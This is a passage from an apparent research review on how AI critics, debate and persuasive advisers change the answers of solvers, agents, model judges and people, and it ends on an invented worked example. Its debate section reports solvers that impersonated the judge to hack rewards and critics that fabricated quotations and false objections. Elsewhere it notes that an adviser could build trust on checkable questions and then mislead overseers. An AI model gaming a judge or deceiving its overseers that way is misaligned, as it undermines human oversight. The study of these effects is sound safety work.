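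A critic without an answer key can do something similar by solving the problem itself. Suppose it answers 80% of problems correctly, whether or not the solver did, and the solver always adopts its answer. The repair rate is then 80% and the harm rate 20%, even though the critic never has to read the solution. An experimenter can test whether the critic's comments add anything by sending the solver only the critic's answer and comparing the rates.

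CriticOPD shows why a leaked answer can look better than it is. A student that sees only the right answer can reach it in its rewrite, but training on such rewrites left the student 1.5 points worse than ordinary training did. The researchers attribute this to the student learning to state answers without deriving them. Specific comments with the answer hidden raised accuracy 3.5 points above ordinary training, so those comments must have contained more than the answer.

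To hide the answer, they told the teacher never to reveal it and then deleted any comment that contained it, unless the student's solution already did. This removes comments that state the answer, but not those that leave only one trivial step. It would hardly help with yes/no questions. In the CausalT5K examples, the benchmark's explanation is that the causal claim isn't warranted, which amounts to answering "no". That could also explain why adding the explanation to "incorrect" cut GPT-4 Turbo's harm rate from 31% to 6%. When the solver had already answered "no", the explanation supported that answer and contradicted the verdict.

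Label-free comments can also leak the answer, since GPT-4o could work it out and argue for it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* tries to rule this out by having a judge assess the reasoning without the scenario. The judge found the targeted kind of causal error in 14% of 102 cases, down from 36% with the scenario. The paper treats this drop as evidence against leakage, but a judge would also need the scenario to solve the problem and hint at its answer.

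A more direct check is to give the question and the critique to a model that hasn't seen the solution. If the critique helps that model answer correctly about as often as it helps the solver, the solver may be using it as a hint rather than as a correction. Some useful criticism will fail this check, because explaining an error properly can reveal the answer. Running the same check on critiques of correct solutions would show whether the critic is steering readers towards a particular wrong answer or only casting doubt on the right one.

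## Accurate critics that still break right answers

Hiding who is speaking or swapping the critique can reveal pressure, but many evaluations report only how a solver's score changes when a critic is added. A solver can lose many right answers to a critic that makes no argument, so a large loss doesn't show that the critic persuaded it. A solver can also keep its right answers because it ignores a critic that often objects without cause.

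### A good score offline and a loss in use

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and can use tools. Their critic reads each step and estimates the probability that the run will fail. If the estimate is above 60%, the critic intervenes, up to three times per task. It either undoes the agent's last action and lets the agent try again, which is called a rollback, or leaves the action in place and adds a message saying that it predicts failure and the agent should reconsider. Neither intervention explains what is wrong.

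The critic is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs and the outcome of each run. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from 21 tasks not in the training data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the critic rates a random step from a failed run as riskier than a random step from a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

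The tests covered HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 assistant tasks that involve web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulation). The table gives each agent's success rate without a critic, then the range over four versions of the critic (both kinds of intervention, each with and without recalibrated probabilities).

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
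|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.0% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

The paper's headline figure is MiniMax's 26-point fall on HotPotQA with rollbacks. MiniMax fell 30 to 35 points on GAIA, but that test has only 30 tasks. The best result was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld (p = 0.014). If that p-value doesn't account for the four versions tested, a standard correction raises it to 0.056, which makes the gain much less certain than the losses.

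### When intervening pays

Vasudev and colleagues call the repair rate the recovery rate, r, and the harm rate the disruption rate, d. They measure both by comparing separate runs of each task with and without the critic. If the agent alone fails a share p of the tasks, the accuracy identity implies that the critic helps only if

p × r > (1 − p) × d

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, or

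p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, above which a critic is worth adding. In one run of the 100 HotPotQA tasks, for example, Qwen solved 58 alone. With the critic, it failed 11 of those and solved 7 of the other 42, so d was 19% and r was 17%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or 53%. Qwen alone failed only 42% of the tasks, so adding the critic reduced the number it solved by four.

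Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the tasks without a critic. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the break-even failure rate was 82%. Qwen's failure rate was higher than that, so the rule predicted a gain. On all 202 tasks, each of the four versions raised Qwen's score, by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

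The rule can't fail within the pilot, because it only rearranges the pilot's own counts. Whether it works on new tasks depends on the rates carrying over, and a pilot this small estimates them only roughly. The percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, with 9 of 16 successes disrupted and 16 of 134 failures recovered. A critic that was equally likely to recover or disrupt a task would do at least this well about 11% of the time. A drop like MiniMax's is much easier to detect, since 26 points is a net loss of 13 tasks in 50.

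Even perfect prediction of failures would have gained little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that an oracle critic, which intervenes only when the agent would otherwise fail, would add 7.7 points on HotPotQA for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. This critic never disrupts a run that would have succeeded, so its gain is p × r, which is small because the agents recovered from few of their failures. Picking the better of two finished runs, with perfect knowledge of which was right, would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively.

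### Where the right answers went

The two-run figures also provide a rough re-ask control, which the study otherwise lacks. If both were ordinary runs without a critic, each of Qwen's runs solved about 11 tasks in 100 that the other failed. Rerunning Qwen would then disrupt 11 of its 57 successes (19%), the same rate as with the critic, and recover 11 of its 43 failures (26%), compared with 17% with the critic. Qwen's loss may therefore come from fixing fewer failed answers than a plain rerun would, rather than from breaking more correct ones. MiniMax differs because a rerun would disrupt about 17% of its successes, while its 26-point fall requires a disruption rate of at least 41%.

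Most of MiniMax's loss on HotPotQA came from runs that never produced an answer. The share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1% with the critic, because repeated interventions used up the agent's limited steps. Among runs that finished, about 68% of answers were right with the critic and 66% without it. The questions it finished with the critic may have been easier, but there is little sign here that the agent adopted wrong answers under pressure. Qwen had similar failures. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the first step. The critic then intervened, and Qwen started searching and ran out of steps without answering.

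The wording of the message that comes with a rollback explains little of the harm. Qwen scored 54.7% with the message and 53.7% when Vasudev and colleagues removed it. However, replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%, though it raised Qwen's from 49.7% to 54.0%. The experiment can't show whether those explanations persuaded MiniMax or merely distracted it.

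Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. The comparison between agents supports this. Before recalibration, the critic intervened about 2.5 times per task with GLM and 2.8 times with MiniMax, yet rollbacks did not lower GLM's HotPotQA score but lowered MiniMax's by 26 points.

But the critic was also less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In the Qwen run above, it intervened three times on 78 of the 100 tasks, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. So the critic intervened on at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen could solve alone, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%. AUROC doesn't capture this because it measures how well the critic ranks steps, whatever the threshold for intervening. Long failed runs may also have raised the AUROC by supplying many late steps that were easy to recognise, whereas all the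 disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues traced began in the first two steps.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. At every setting from 0.4 to 0.9, Qwen scored between 43% and 54%, below the 57% it scored unaided. Intervening at random at the same rate as the critic gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. That difference is too small for the experiment to detect, so the critic's choice of when to intervene may have been little better than chance.

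### A precise reviewer that the solver ignores

Calling a critic safe because few right answers change is the opposite mistake. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one, a pipeline, a planner outlines an approach, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. In the other, a broadcast design, three peers discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

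They measured the reviewer and the response separately:

- Precision is the share of objections that concern wrong answers.
- The coupling rate is the share of objections to wrong answers after which the next answer is different.
- The susceptibility rate is the same share for objections to right answers.
- Net repair gain is the number of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the number that go from right to wrong, divided by all answers reviewed.

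| | Pipeline | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Coupling rate | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Susceptibility rate | 19.9% | 64.8% |
| Repair rate | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Harm rate | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Net repair gain | +5.8 points | +6.7 points |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often when it objected, but the solver usually kept its answer. Coupling and susceptibility, which together describe uptake, were both much higher in the broadcast design. The broadcast peers also distinguished true from false objections better, with a d′ of about 1.1 against 0.4 for the pipeline. That comparison is loose because each design produced its own answers and objections.

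Changing a wrong answer does not always correct it. In one pipeline run, the solver answered 1 to a recurrence question whose correct answer was 1 + 1/2²⁰²⁰. The reviewer objected and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct warning that went unheeded. The warning was correct, but the proposed answer was slightly too small, so copying it would have raised the coupling rate and still left the answer wrong. The study counts an objection as useful whenever the solver's answer is wrong, even if the objection misidentifies the error.

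Objections to wrong answers led to a repair 28.6% of the time in the broadcast design and 5.1% of the time in the pipeline, a ratio of 5.6. Higher uptake accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 2.0 arises because 30.6% of changed answers were right in the broadcast design, compared with 15.1% in the pipeline.

Most of this difference does not show up in net repair gain. The published rates imply that about 36% of answers were right before review in the pipeline and 59% in the broadcast design. The broadcast peers repaired a larger share of wrong answers but had fewer to repair. At the pipeline's starting accuracy, their repair and harm rates would have given a net gain of about 14 points instead of 6.7. The similar net gains suggest that much of the broadcast design's lead in final accuracy came from better answers before review.

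Yang and colleagues tried to make the pipeline's solver use the reviewer's comments more. When they required it to begin by acknowledging the comments, the coupling rate instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures), and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. A sentence of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a critique has influenced the answer. Placing the comments directly in the solver's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%, although the coupling rate stayed below the original pipeline's.

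More uptake doesn't always improve accuracy. On a sample of 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B in the acting roles, the coupling rate was 74.2% in the broadcast design and 9.2% in the pipeline, but the pipeline was more accurate (65.6% versus 58.7%). A single Gemma model that retried without a reviewer reached 60.5%, slightly above the broadcast design.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

Two critics that are wrong equally often can do very different amounts of damage. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to build a prediction model from a table of data. The search had 96 possible configurations and eight rounds. Each round revealed the score of one configuration, and the search kept the best so far. Scores are the prediction models' AUC, the same measure as AUROC.

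To control the errors, Du and colleagues started with a reference policy that made good choices and replaced some of them with bad ones. The replacement was either an untried configuration chosen at random (a random error) or the untried configuration with the lowest score (a worst-choice error). They varied the share of replaced choices from none to all and ran each condition 30 times on nine datasets.

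When every choice was replaced, random errors lowered AUC by at most 0.005, while worst-choice errors lowered it by 0.019 to 0.093. Worst-choice errors lowered AUC by more than 0.01 only once they made up 60% of choices on the three most sensitive datasets, and 90% or more on the others.

The difference arises because the search keeps its best result. A random error amounts to a round of random search, which sometimes finds something good and can't erase an earlier success, while a worst-choice error almost always wastes the round. Du and colleagues found that one to three good rounds were usually enough, so an eight-round search can still succeed with five or more wasted rounds.

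They also derived a condition for a critic to beat random search. Suppose that in each round it has probability q of picking the best of m random configurations, probability β of wasting the round, and otherwise picks at random. A good pick is worth m random tries and a wasted one is worth none, so T rounds are worth on average

T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random tries. The critic can help only if q(m − 1) > β, but meeting this condition isn't enough. Take q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, and suppose that half of the configurations are good. A critic round finds a good one with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 46%, compared with 50% for a random round. When good configurations are common, extra tries add little and a wasted round costs a lot.

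A real critic, Llama-3.1-8B, also did damage. It assessed the results so far and chose the next configuration in a single response, and it did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. Its largest loss was 0.245 AUC, on the Adult dataset. In the injection experiment, choosing the worst option every time lost only 0.084 AUC on that dataset. The best of any eight different configurations must be at least as good as the best of the eight worst, so the two experiments probably started from different configurations, and their losses aren't directly comparable.

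One run on Adult shows that a critic can judge results correctly and still give bad advice. The critic repeatedly noted that LightGBM, a decision-tree method, had performed well, with a score of 0.930. It then moved towards weaker methods and ended on one that scored 0.651. The search still returned the 0.930 result, so the bad advice wasted rounds but didn't lose the good configuration.

The same critic did far less damage in a larger and longer search. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, the loss of 0.245 on Adult disappeared, but Du and colleagues increased both numbers together, so they can't tell which change mattered. Random errors do more harm in a critique-and-revise loop, because the new answer normally replaces the old one. The result carries over only if the loop keeps earlier answers and can reliably choose between them.

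### What a harm rate can settle

The harm rate, the repair rate and the solver's starting accuracy are enough to decide whether a critic is safe to deploy with a particular solver on similar tasks. An operator should not use Vasudev and colleagues' critic with MiniMax on HotPotQA, whether the agent was persuaded, got distracted or ran out of steps. Calling the critic persuasive also requires the controls for pressure.

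A low harm rate depends just as much on the receiver. The precision, recall and counts that Yang and colleagues report imply that the pipeline's reviewer objected to about 22% of the right answers it saw. The solver changed its answer after only a fifth of those objections, so about 4% of right answers changed. If the same comments went to a solver that changed its answer after false objections as often as the broadcast peers did, about 14% of right answers would change.

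## When the receiver is a judge or a person

A critique can also go to an overseer, meaning a judge model or a person who decides whether to accept a solution but doesn't rewrite it. The critique can then change only the overseer's belief about the solution. The counterpart of a broken solution is therefore a correct solution that the overseer rejects after reading the critique but would have accepted without it.

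Most of the reasoning about solvers on two-option questions also applies to overseers, since a verdict has only two options. But an objection pushes a solver to change whatever answer it gave, while it pushes an overseer only towards rejection. A critic that always objects therefore cannot bring about the acceptance of a correct solution that the overseer already doubts.

### Flaws known in advance

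Early work on critics for human overseers measured how many flaws people found rather than the verdicts they reached. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. People who could see the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of the flaws they listed came directly from the critiques.

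A longer list of flaws isn't proof of better judgment, because a reader who believes a misleading critique of a good summary also lists more flaws. To tell real flaws from invented ones, an experimenter has to know what is wrong with the summary. Saunders and colleagues knew this for one set of summaries, because the people who wrote them made them deliberately misleading and recorded the intended flaws. Readers found those flaws 50% more often with the model's help, an increase that invented flaws can't explain. But every summary in this set was flawed, so, like RealCritic's all-wrong version, it can't measure how critiques affect judgments of good work.

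Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and they measured discrimination separately, as the probability the model assigned to the answer containing a flaw. As models grew, their critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with these scores, which suggests that the models detected some flaws their critiques left out. A verdict alone from such a model could contain information that its critiques lack.

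OpenAI's later code critics show a trade-off between finding bugs and inventing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into working code, described each one, and checked that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They judged whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it invented problems or complained about trivial ones.

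Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the length with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and gave each a bonus for every passage it commented on. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique. Suppose each comment on a correct program has a 10% chance of describing a serious bug that doesn't exist. An overseer who rejects code because of any serious complaint would then reject 10% of correct programs if each critique had one comment, and 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if each had four independent comments.

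Contractors who started from the critic's comments and could edit them often deleted some, including some of the false alarms. Together with the critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. The tests used code with known bugs, so they don't show how often the remaining false alarms would lead someone to reject a correct program. Most of the critic's training code also had bugs, partly because contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code and training on it produced worse critics.

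A model trained on human ratings may learn to convince the raters instead of to be right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) claimed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on models that answer questions. A later re-examination found bugs in the study and did not reproduce the effect. Wen and colleagues have replied, but the claim is still too uncertain to support any conclusion about critics by itself.

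### A critic that earns more by attacking

The evidence is more direct when the rater is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google DeepMind model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting the errors of whatever gives the reward.) A weaker judge model, which stayed fixed during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r.

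Unlike the rewards based on a solver's revision, this one doesn't depend on whether the solution is right. Suppose the judge would give a right solution 80% of its votes after a neutral comment, 95% after a confirmation and 70% after a complaint about an ambiguity in the question. The critic's reward is 0.05 for confirming and 0.30 for complaining. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and others to make the strongest case against the solution. Critics with either prompt often conceded early in training, but by the end they behaved the same way and rarely conceded.

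By then, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that the critic objects. It has to assess whether the objection is valid, much as in an assigned-direction test where the critic always attacks. Debate still helped. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such text, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. With a critic, it stayed near its peak.

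Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong solutions equally often and 1 when it makes no mistakes. The coefficient stayed stable under debate and fell without it. This is good evidence that debate helps the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the coefficient combines the two kinds of error. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones scores 0.53, while a judge that accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones scores 0.54. The share of right solutions that the judge rejects could rise from 5% to 20% with almost no change in the coefficient.

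Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Before training, the solver was right a little under two thirds of the time. Unless it had since become much worse, most of the solutions the judge rejected were correct, and the critic must have persuaded the judge to reject nearly all the correct solutions. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. At 150 words, the critic still used more bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. The limits also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

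In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared rewarding a critic for judging solutions correctly with rewarding it for convincing a judge of the truth. The solutions came from a fixed solver, and the critic's training used the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so. It improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict by defending right solutions and refuting wrong ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or its votes too noisy.

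Both this second reward and the debate reward favor rejecting wrong solutions, but on correct solutions the second reward favors acceptance while the debate reward still favors rejection. The debate critic could improve just by attacking, while the truthful critic had to choose the right side and argue it well. The truthful critic's slow progress shows that an accurate critic can still be a poor influence on an overseer, as the pipeline's reviewer was on its solver.

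Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy, although the replies also used capital letters and accusations. With the standard judge, replies brought no further benefit.

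But bad verdicts don't always produce a bad solver. In one run with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict and the solver to give wrong answers. Throughout training, the critic claimed nonexistent arithmetic errors and the judge believed it, yet the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Solving the problem correctly was probably still the easiest way for the solver to win votes. A study that reports only the solver's accuracy could therefore miss a great deal of harm to the judge.

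### When the judge checks the critic's claims

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the solution. They trained no models and measured only whether the judge's verdicts improved. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the solver argued for its own answer with no critic.

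Debate helped in three of five model pairings. The stronger model in each pair wrote both the solution and the critique, and the weaker one judged. The table shows debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the claims itself when its verdict was right.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, critic present |
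|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic that is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. They conclude that the judge must also check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

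The second failure resembles the way a bare verdict pressures a solver. A judge that stops working through the problem because it has already seen an opinion loses information, even if the opinion is honest. But in every pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell from these results whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt, and a simpler one halved it to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

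In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. If the critic had pushed the judge to reject solutions regardless of whether they were right, the judge would have rejected more right solutions as well. The critic could also agree with a solution, so it could help the judge accept right ones. Opus 4.5 tended to reject right solutions when it saw only the answer, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

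It is less clear that checking protected the judges. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which is also what a judge would score by copying the critic. A judge that checked well should do better than the critic by catching some of its mistakes. The clearest test would be a persuasive false objection to a correct solution, but these critics seldom raised one, and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. The judges may therefore have rejected few correct solutions more because the critics raised few false objections than because the judges resisted them. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge gave way when its critic raised such objections freely.

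This difference between the critics may also explain why the two studies' findings on replies conflict, since a solver has more to correct in a reply when the critic has learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that further rounds changed few verdicts.

### People and models reading the same debates

The evidence on people comes from questions with two possible answers, so harm and repair rates have their usual meaning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and picked again.

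Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When people instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The first result needs careful interpretation because these people's accuracy started below 50%, where random switching raises it. The percentages are consistent with 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had tossed a coin after reading, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. However, two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. The percentages for all three groups are consistent with a total of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Random switching can't explain a rise that starts so close to 50%, so the debates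 probably did inform people.

The single adviser could have persuaded many people even though its score almost didn't change. About half of these people started with the right answer, so equal harm and repair rates would have cancelled out.

Results for model judges were mixed. After the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a fall that could be chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the benefits for people extend to models.

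Different starting accuracies could account for part of the contrast. A net gain of 15 among the 92 people could come, for example, from 23 repairs and 8 breaks, a repair rate of 43% and a harm rate of 21%. A judge with the same rates that started at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, would finish at about 74%. The same response to debate would therefore raise accuracy in people and lower it in a model. Carro and colleagues note that the models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement.

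They also gave model judges a general belief about each subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked reliably. Half of the judges got a true belief and the rest got a false one. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before and after.

| | Judges given a true belief | Judges given a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Single adviser | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |

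The overall scores barely changed in either condition. But the single adviser moved both groups' scores towards 50%, as pressure would, while the debate left each group slightly more attached to its starting belief. A judge that hears both sides can choose the arguments that support what it already believes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with false beliefs. The prompts told the judges both to hold the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model weighed conflicting instructions.

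### Advisers assigned to right or wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up.

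When the adviser disagreed with a participant, it argued for a false answer if the participant was right and for the correct answer if the participant was wrong. Its success rate is therefore the harm rate in the first case and the repair rate in the second. In the rows below, "feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

| Adviser | Participants' first answers | Harm rate | Repair rate |
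|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with feedback | Least confident | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5, no feedback | Confident | 48% | 81% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | Confident | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5, with feedback | Confident | 63% | 78% |
| Another person, with feedback | Confident | 33% | 65% |

On questions where participants had little idea of the answer, GPT-4.5 argued for falsehoods at least as successfully as for truths. Their average accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. A critic with no information would have nearly the same rates, although GPT-4.5 could support its claims at length. People could tell true arguments from false ones only when they had been confident in their first answer, perhaps because they knew enough to check the model's claims. This is discouraging for oversight, which matters most on questions that the overseer can't answer alone.

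The hint, a single message that gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons, serves as a control for the argument. Replacing it with a conversation raised the repair rate by 56 points and the harm rate by 16. On these questions, the arguments did much more than add pressure. By contrast, the reasoning in Kim and Khashabi's challenges to models raised both rates by similar amounts.

Arguments could still do serious harm. In the last discussion of this experiment, the adviser always attacked the right answer that the participant had been most confident about (95% on average). Participants changed 42% of these answers after the conversation and 17% after the hint. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 3% would change by chance, although they calculated this from the stated confidence and didn't measure it by asking again.

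The harm depended on the adviser's record in the four earlier discussions and on whether participants could learn that record:

| Adviser's earlier answers | Conversation, feedback | Hint, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 25% | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 6% | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, participants learned to resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but one that had always been right could then easily mislead them. Trusting a good record is reasonable because the record is evidence, but an adviser could earn that trust on questions an overseer can check and then use it to mislead on one the overseer can't. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference, and an adviser that had argued for four wrong answers in a row still talked 48% of participants out of a right answer.

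The comparison of GPT-5 with human advisers shows that a more persuasive adviser can be less useful. In that experiment, half of the participants were right before the last discussion. The rates in the first table imply that accuracy then rose to about 58% with GPT-5 and 66% with another person. GPT-5 corrected somewhat more wrong answers but overturned almost twice as many right ones. The gap between how often true and false arguments persuaded participants was wider for human advisers (32 percentage points) than for GPT-5 (15), but that difference could be due to chance.

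The human advisers had also answered the questions beforehand, so Jones and colleagues could compare people defending their own answers with people arguing against them. Advisers who argued for a false answer they had chosen persuaded 43% of participants, compared with 26% for those who argued for a false answer they had rejected. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that people argue for a falsehood more convincingly when they believe it. If so, an assigned-direction test would underestimate the harm that human critics do through honest mistakes.

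## What the designs share, where they differ, and one combined test worked through

Every design in this table compares a receiver's behaviour under different conditions. The difference between the conditions determines which explanation for a broken answer the comparison can rule out.

| Design and example | What varies | What stays fixed | Right solutions included? | Cause of harm ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
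| Separate counts of breaks and repairs (Xie and colleagues) | Critic | Solver, problems | Yes | None |
| All-wrong test set (*RealCritic*) | Critic | Wrong solutions | No | None |
| Runs with and without a critic (Vasudev and colleagues) | Whether a critic intervenes | Agent, tasks | Yes | None |
| Re-ask control (Li and colleagues) | Critique or no critique | Solver, tasks | Yes, but the critic knows which are perfect | Answers changing by themselves |
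| Fact-free challenges (Xu and colleagues) | Opposing, supporting or neutral message | Absence of facts about the question | Yes | Factual mistakes by the critic |
| Assigned direction (Ming and colleagues) | Critic's instructions and sources | Solver, questions | Yes | Critic's choice of when to object |
| Graded reasoning and tone (Kim and Khashabi) | Amount of reasoning, wording | Alternative answer | Yes | Differences in the answer proposed |
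| Speaker removed (Hu and Qu) | Who asserts the answer | Answer asserted | Yes | Deference to a named speaker |
| Agreement and titles (Qu and colleagues) | Peers' answers and titles | Question, number of peers | Yes | Mere presence of peer messages |
| Verdict removed (*Epistemic Regret Minimization*) | "Incorrect" and comments | Solver, scenarios | Yes | Explicit verdict |
| Message swapped (Zhang and Emu) | Problem the message is about | Sender, approximate length | No first answers | Receiving any message |

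No row separates all the causes. For example, removing the speaker doesn't show whether the critic's objections were sound, and a re-ask control doesn't show which part of a critique did the damage. Hu and Qu recommend separately reporting the harm from a plain re-ask, an unattributed assertion and the same assertion with a source, along with the difference the source makes. Their assertions contain no argument, so a test of critics also needs a condition that keeps the argument and removes everything else.

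### Four messages and 400 solutions

Suppose an experimenter has an answer key and collects 200 right and 200 wrong solutions from one solver. A critic without the key comments on all 400, including those it approves. The solver then revises each solution four times, in separate conversations, after four different messages:

- a neutral request to check the solution, about as long as a typical critique
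- the sentence "This is wrong", whatever the critic thought
- the full critique, with the critic's title, verdict and expressions of confidence
- a stripped critique, which keeps the specific comments but removes the title, verdict and confidence wording

These results are invented.

| Message | Right solutions broken | Wrong solutions repaired | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | 8 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 4% | 10% |
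| "This is wrong" | 36 of 200 | 28 of 200 | 18% | 14% |
| Full critique | 44 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 22% | 40% |
| Stripped critique | 16 of 200 | 72 of 200 | 8% | 36% |

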